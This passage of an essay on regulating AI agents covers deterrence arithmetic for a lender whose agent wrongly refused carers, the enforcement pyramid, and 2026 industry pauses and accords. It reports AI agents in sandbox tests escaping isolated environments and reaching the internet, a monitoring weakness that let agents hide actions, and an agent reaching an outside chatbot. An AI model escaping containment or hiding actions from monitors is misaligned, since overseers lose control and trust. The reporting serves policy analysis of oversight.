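The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, returned to the subject on 26 November. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) states that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and when they interact. It also states that shared technologies and suppliers are tying financial firms more closely together. Reuters' *Bailey, gouverneur de la Banque d'Angleterre, appelle à une initiative internationale* reports that Bailey called the same day for other countries to join in testing models, because AI crosses borders.

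According to Business Quarter, the committee thinks the most important parts of the financial system still make only limited use of agents, and it wants safeguards to develop as agents gain more authority and independence. A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October gives some support to that view. Of the firms that answered in full, 46 per cent used agents that could act within defined limits, 22 per cent used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy. Most firms therefore still have time to test how they would stop an agent before they depend on it as heavily as the lender does.

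The committee also warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster than banks and regulators can respond, even if every agent works as intended. If 200,000 savers each told an agent to find the best interest rate, and all the agents moved £10,000 out of the same bank on the same afternoon, the bank would lose £2 billion of deposits in a few hours. No firm would have a faulty agent to switch off, and stopping any one agent would keep only £10,000 in the bank.

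## Whether withdrawal can be the only sanction

An authority that can stop an AI system may still be reluctant to do it. If the FCA withdrew the lender's licence, borrowers would have one fewer lender and blameless employees would lose their jobs. The lender knows this and may expect the FCA to hold back. Yet the case for relying on withdrawal alone assumes that the threat of it makes firms careful, and that accountability requires nothing more once an authority has withdrawn the licence.

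### How likely the threat must be

A threat deters a firm that cares only about money if the cost of the punishment, multiplied by the probability of suffering it, exceeds the gain from carelessness. Suppose the lender can save £20 million over several years by skipping its safeguards, such as retests, monitoring and reserve loan officers. Losing its licence would cost it £400 million. If p is the probability that a careless lender loses its licence, the threat works only if, in millions of pounds,

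$$400\,p>20$$

so p must be above 5 per cent.

Now suppose the FCA discovers the carelessness in 40 per cent of cases but, for fear of harming customers, revokes the licence in only one in 20 of those. Then p is 2 per cent and the expected loss is £8 million, so on average the lender gains £12 million by skipping the safeguards. More inspectors would not solve the problem, because even if they caught every careless lender, an equally reluctant FCA would revoke only 5 per cent of the licences, and the expected loss would only equal the saving.

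A fine can make up the difference. If the FCA also fines careless lenders £50 million in 30 per cent of all cases, the expected loss rises by £15 million to £23 million. The lender is then better off keeping its safeguards, although neither the fine nor the threat to its licence would be enough alone. The margin is small. If the FCA imposed the fine in 23 per cent of cases, the total would be £19.5 million and carelessness would be profitable again.

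A milder form of withdrawal may also deter better than a harsher one. The agent earns the lender £40 million a year, so banning it for three years would cost the lender £120 million. The FCA might be willing to impose this ban in 25 per cent of cases, because the rest of the lender's business could continue. The expected loss would then be £30 million, without any fine.

Managers don't always reason like this. One who would lose her career along with the licence may fear a 2 per cent chance of withdrawal more than the £8 million figure implies. Another may treat the chance as zero because no lender she knows has ever lost its licence.

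### The deterrence trap

Parliament could try to make up for a low probability of punishment with a bigger penalty. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, explains why this stops working against companies. He imagines a company with $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If it has a 25 per cent chance of being punished, a fine of $4 million cancels out the gain. At 8 per cent, the fine would have to be $12.5 million, which is more than the company has. Coffee calls this the deterrence trap. A court can threaten to imprison a person who can't pay, but it can't imprison a company.

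Withdrawal has a similar limit, because an authority can't take away more than the licence is worth. For a lender close to insolvency, that limit may be very low. If closure would lose its shareholders only £10 million, and skipping the safeguards would gain them £20 million, even the certainty of losing the licence would not deter them.

Coffee also thinks that companies can conceal many offences, since the victims may not know they have been harmed. Each refused carer received one letter and could not see the other 299. Safety offences also often involve judgement, so the people responsible can rationalise their actions without thinking of them as illegal. A manager who sincerely believes that monthly retests are unnecessary will not expect to be punished, however severe the penalty.

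Severe penalties can also fall on people who did nothing wrong. Coffee is mainly concerned with shareholders, but a lender's clerks and borrowers would suffer too. This is one reason judges hesitate to impose severe penalties, so they may be less likely to use a harsher one. Coffee recommends pursuing the responsible individuals as well as the firm. The same evidence often works against both, and each defendant has a reason to testify against the others in return for a lighter sentence.

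### The enforcement pyramid

In 1992 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators arrange their sanctions in a pyramid. In their example, a regulator first tries to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes. It suspends the firm's licence only after that, and revokes it permanently as a last resort. The regulator moves up the pyramid when the firm refuses to cooperate, and relents when the firm starts to comply. The width of each layer reflects how often a regulator would use that sanction, with persuasion at the wide base.

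Ayres and Braithwaite noted that different industries need different steps. For the lender, the FCA might start by asking for retests. It could then require an employee to approve certain refusals. After that, it could impose a fine, and then ban the agent from refusing anyone, before it considered withdrawing the licence.

They argued that a regulator whose only effective power is to withdraw a licence is often in a weak position. Taking a television station off the air, for instance, is so drastic that a regulator can defend it politically only after an extraordinary offence, and the station knows that. They compared this with criminal trials in which juries acquit guilty defendants because they think the mandatory sentence is too harsh.

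A pyramid of sanctions also discourages delay. Even when a safeguard is cheap, a firm may find it cheaper to negotiate about it for a year, unless each refusal brings a heavier penalty. Escalating penalties give the lender less reason to prolong its talks with the FCA.

Part of the argument rests on Braithwaite's fieldwork in mines, nursing homes and drug companies. He found that managers sometimes made costly changes because they thought it right to obey the law, even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Treating such people as crooks from the start made them resentful and less cooperative. Friendly inspectors also got more information, because staff took them aside to point out problems that head office would not pay to fix. The FCA needs this kind of help from the engineer who knows about the agent's notes. If any problem she reports could lead to the lender losing its licence,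 she has a strong reason to say nothing.

But Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to keep the power to revoke licences. They thought that persuasion works best when a firm knows that the regulator can do something much worse. Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite had earlier compared 96 Australian regulators and identified a group that had enormous powers, such as closing down insurers or keeping new drugs off the market, but never or hardly ever used them.

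That finding may mean that firms behaved so well that the regulators did not need their powers, or that the regulators were too timid to use them. Counting revoked licences doesn't settle the question either. The FCA cancels hundreds of permissions each year, but many belong to firms that have stopped trading or failed to pay their fees, so the total doesn't show the lender how often a large, profitable firm loses its licence for carelessness.

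John Braithwaite's website lists later research that he regards as evidence for the approach, including a 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues of studies on deterring corporate crime. The review found the most consistent effects where authorities combined several kinds of measures. This fits the lender's case, in which a fine and a threat to the licence work only together. However, Braithwaite's list may leave out unfavourable studies, and regulators have found gradual escalation difficult.

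AI makes one of those difficulties worse. If the FCA gives the lender 30 days to answer a warning letter, the agent will make 360,000 more decisions in that time, and about 3,600 of them will be wrong at the 1 per cent error rate assumed earlier. A regulator therefore shouldn't wait until it reaches the top of the pyramid to stop serious harm. It can restrict the agent at once as a precaution and work out afterwards whether the lender deserves punishment.

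### Fines as a cost of business

Supporters of withdrawal can reply that the pyramid gives firms too many chances to pay fines instead of complying. In the lender's case, skipping the safeguards saves £20 million, while a 30 per cent chance of a £50 million fine costs £15 million on average. A lender that faces only fines can put the money aside, raise its interest rates slightly and carry on. Malgieri and Pasquale warn that firms treat small fines this way. A lender that loses its licence has to stop lending, however much money it has set aside.

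Parliament could also overcome the regulator's reluctance by removing its discretion. If the FCA had to revoke the licence of every careless lender it discovered, a careless lender would face a 40 per cent chance of losing £400 million. The expected loss would be £160 million, eight times the saving. Ayres and Braithwaite included mandatory punishment among a government's options and compared it to an army burning the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows the army can't retreat.

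But somebody would have to define carelessness in advance. If a single missed retest counted, a minor lapse could close the lender and leave its customers looking for credit elsewhere. Officials who thought this absurd would probably find that no lapse had occurred, much as the juries did. Lenders would also have a strong reason to hide their mistakes. Mandatory withdrawal is easier to defend for a few grave offences that are fairly easy to prove, such as destroying records or lying to the regulator.

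The argument still shows why a regulator should not rely on fines alone. A lender that has already paid a £50 million fine has more reason to change if the next penalty would be losing the agent, and the one after that losing its licence.

### OpenAI's restrictions on its own systems

A company can also restrict its own system without waiting for an order. OpenAI did so several times in 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its own risk framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that OpenAI paused some work on the model for this reason.

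After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, but smaller runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. It decided for itself when to stop and restart, and its own statements are the main evidence that it kept to the pause.

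When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers the full power of the model's cyber functions, according to Fried (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. The release began with organisations that OpenAI had vetted through its Daybreak programme (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). A regulator could impose a similar limit and leave the model available for other work. But OpenAI set Astra's limit and chose the testers itself, and it can change either.

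OpenAI paused training in September after an agent it was training reached an outside chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the pause lasted 11 days.

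During the pause, OpenAI blocked internet access and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped these isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had set up wrongly. OpenAI says it made the necessary repairs before it resumed training. It also says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

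OpenAI therefore decided on the pause, designed the tests, judged the results and approved its own return to training. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had separately examined its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

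These restrictions are some evidence for Ayres and Braithwaite's view that firms will accept costs without a formal order. However, OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure, so its motives are hard to separate. The main weakness of a self-imposed pause is that the company can end it as soon as waiting becomes too expensive. When a regulator imposes the restriction, someone who doesn't profit from the system decides whether it is ready to return.

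### Finding out what happened

If the FCA orders the lender to stop using its agent, nobody has to find out why the agent refused the carers. The order may even make that harder to find out. An engineer might delete the agent's notes to show that the lender has dealt with the problem, and the developer might retire the version of the model that made the decisions. The FCA should therefore order the lender, at the same time, to preserve the evidence, including the agent's notes, the system prompt, the log of each application, the test results and the managers' messages about those results. The FCA should also ask the developer to keep the old version of the model available.

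Storage costs too little to justify not keeping the records. If the record of each application takes up two megabytes, a year's records come to less than nine terabytes, which fits on one large hard disc. The records contain sensitive personal information, so the lender also needs rules about who may see them and when to delete them.

Someone with no stake in the answer should then examine the records. In aviation, accident investigators do this separately from the authority that grounds the aircraft. An equivalent body for AI could run the preserved agent on altered applications and question the engineer and her manager. It could publish its findings even if the lender had given up its licence and no longer needed anything from the FCA.

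OpenAI's review of its models' past activity, under way since July, shows why the records matter. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Pausing the models could not have identified those organisations. But OpenAI is conducting the review itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it has found every organisation affected.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to learn more through its investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts, in its summary *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC can demand this information without first taking any product off the market.

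### Paying the people harmed

Suppose the 300 refused carers lost an average of £4,000 each, or £1.2 million in total, because they had to borrow elsewhere at higher rates. Taking away the lender's licence would not repay them, and a large fine could leave the lender with too little money to do so. The FCA could avoid this by making the lender compensate the carers before it pays any fine.

Existing liability rules would help only some of the carers. A duty to compensate everyone whom a faulty agent had wrongly refused would cover the rest, and compulsory insurance would protect them if the lender became insolvent. Motor insurance works in a similar way, since an injured pedestrian's compensation doesn't depend on the driver's wealth. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a £1.2 million claim, the insurer would pay an average of £12,000 a year. The insurer would probably charge more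 to a lender that skipped its retests, which would give the lender another reason to carry them out.

Insurers might be reluctant to offer this cover because many lenders could use the same model. If 50 lenders had the same fault, an insurer that covered them all might face £60 million of claims at once. Insurance can also make a lender less careful, so the policy should require the lender to pay part of each claim. Somebody would still need to find the carers, since most would not know that the agent had treated them unfairly.

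In the United States, a new federal task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president announced the group on 4 October and that it will produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That would be around the start of February 2027.

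### Checks before and after release

Withdrawal can itself cause harm if it comes too late. Malgieri and Pasquale cite Italy's 2023 orders against ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app. They think both orders were justified, but report that many users were distressed when they lost the services. Once people depend on a system, an authority may harm them whether it stops the system or leaves it running. Authorities would face this choice less often if systems needed a licence before release, as Malgieri and Pasquale propose.

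Malgieri and Pasquale would start by requiring licences for the largest companies' most troubling practices. They suggest that a firm might have to demonstrate fairness and accuracy once its system affects more than 1 million people. At 12,000 applications a day, the lender's agent would pass that number in 84 days if every applicant were a different person. They also intend licences to complement lawsuits and audits, so even these advocates of licensing do not think that the power to grant or withdraw a licence is enough.

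A regulator can also start with a narrow permission and widen it later. If the lender's agent could decide only 1,200 applications a day at first, it would make about 12 errors a day instead of 120, and loan officers would stay in practice by deciding the rest. However, rare faults would take longer to appear. The lender would have refused about 30 carers instead of 300 in the same period, but staff would have had fewer cases in which to notice the pattern, so they would also need to test the agent with invented applications.

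Because the agent's notes keep changing how it behaves, the lender can't rely on a test done before launch. Auditors would have to return regularly, choose their own test cases and speak to staff without a manager in the room. Their audits would also make the threat of punishment more credible. If they raised the share of careless lenders the FCA discovers from 40 to 60 per cent, and the FCA punished the same proportion of the lenders it discovered, a careless lender's expected loss would rise from £23 million to £34.5 million.

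Few AI companies face compulsory audits yet. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Meanwhile, in September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR and Redwood's pilot review gives an idea of what such evaluators might find. Their access would be more useful if they could also verify the repairs and publish their findings without the company's approval.

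On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on the most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power. The proposal would also change who bears the burden of proof, but only if someone outside the company can reject the case.

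The White House accord of 29 September relies mainly on the companies themselves. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to set up internal teams to check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor will examine the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board will review the results and make sure managers fix any problems. Crowell & Moring describe the accord as a voluntary, single-page document. Baker Botts note that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

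The accord therefore resembles the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid without the upper levels. A company that ignores its auditor may suffer bad publicity, and the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but nobody can suspend the company's permission to operate under the accord. The company also hires the auditor, who may not want to lose a client.

By early December the companies had agreed on dates but still had most of the work to do. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies promised at the meeting to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to announce by then how they would keep models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees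 meet by the same date.

The carers will gain little even if the companies keep every promise. Baker Botts lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as the areas the controls cover. An auditor could approve a developer's controls without asking how a lender's agent treats people who look after a sick relative.
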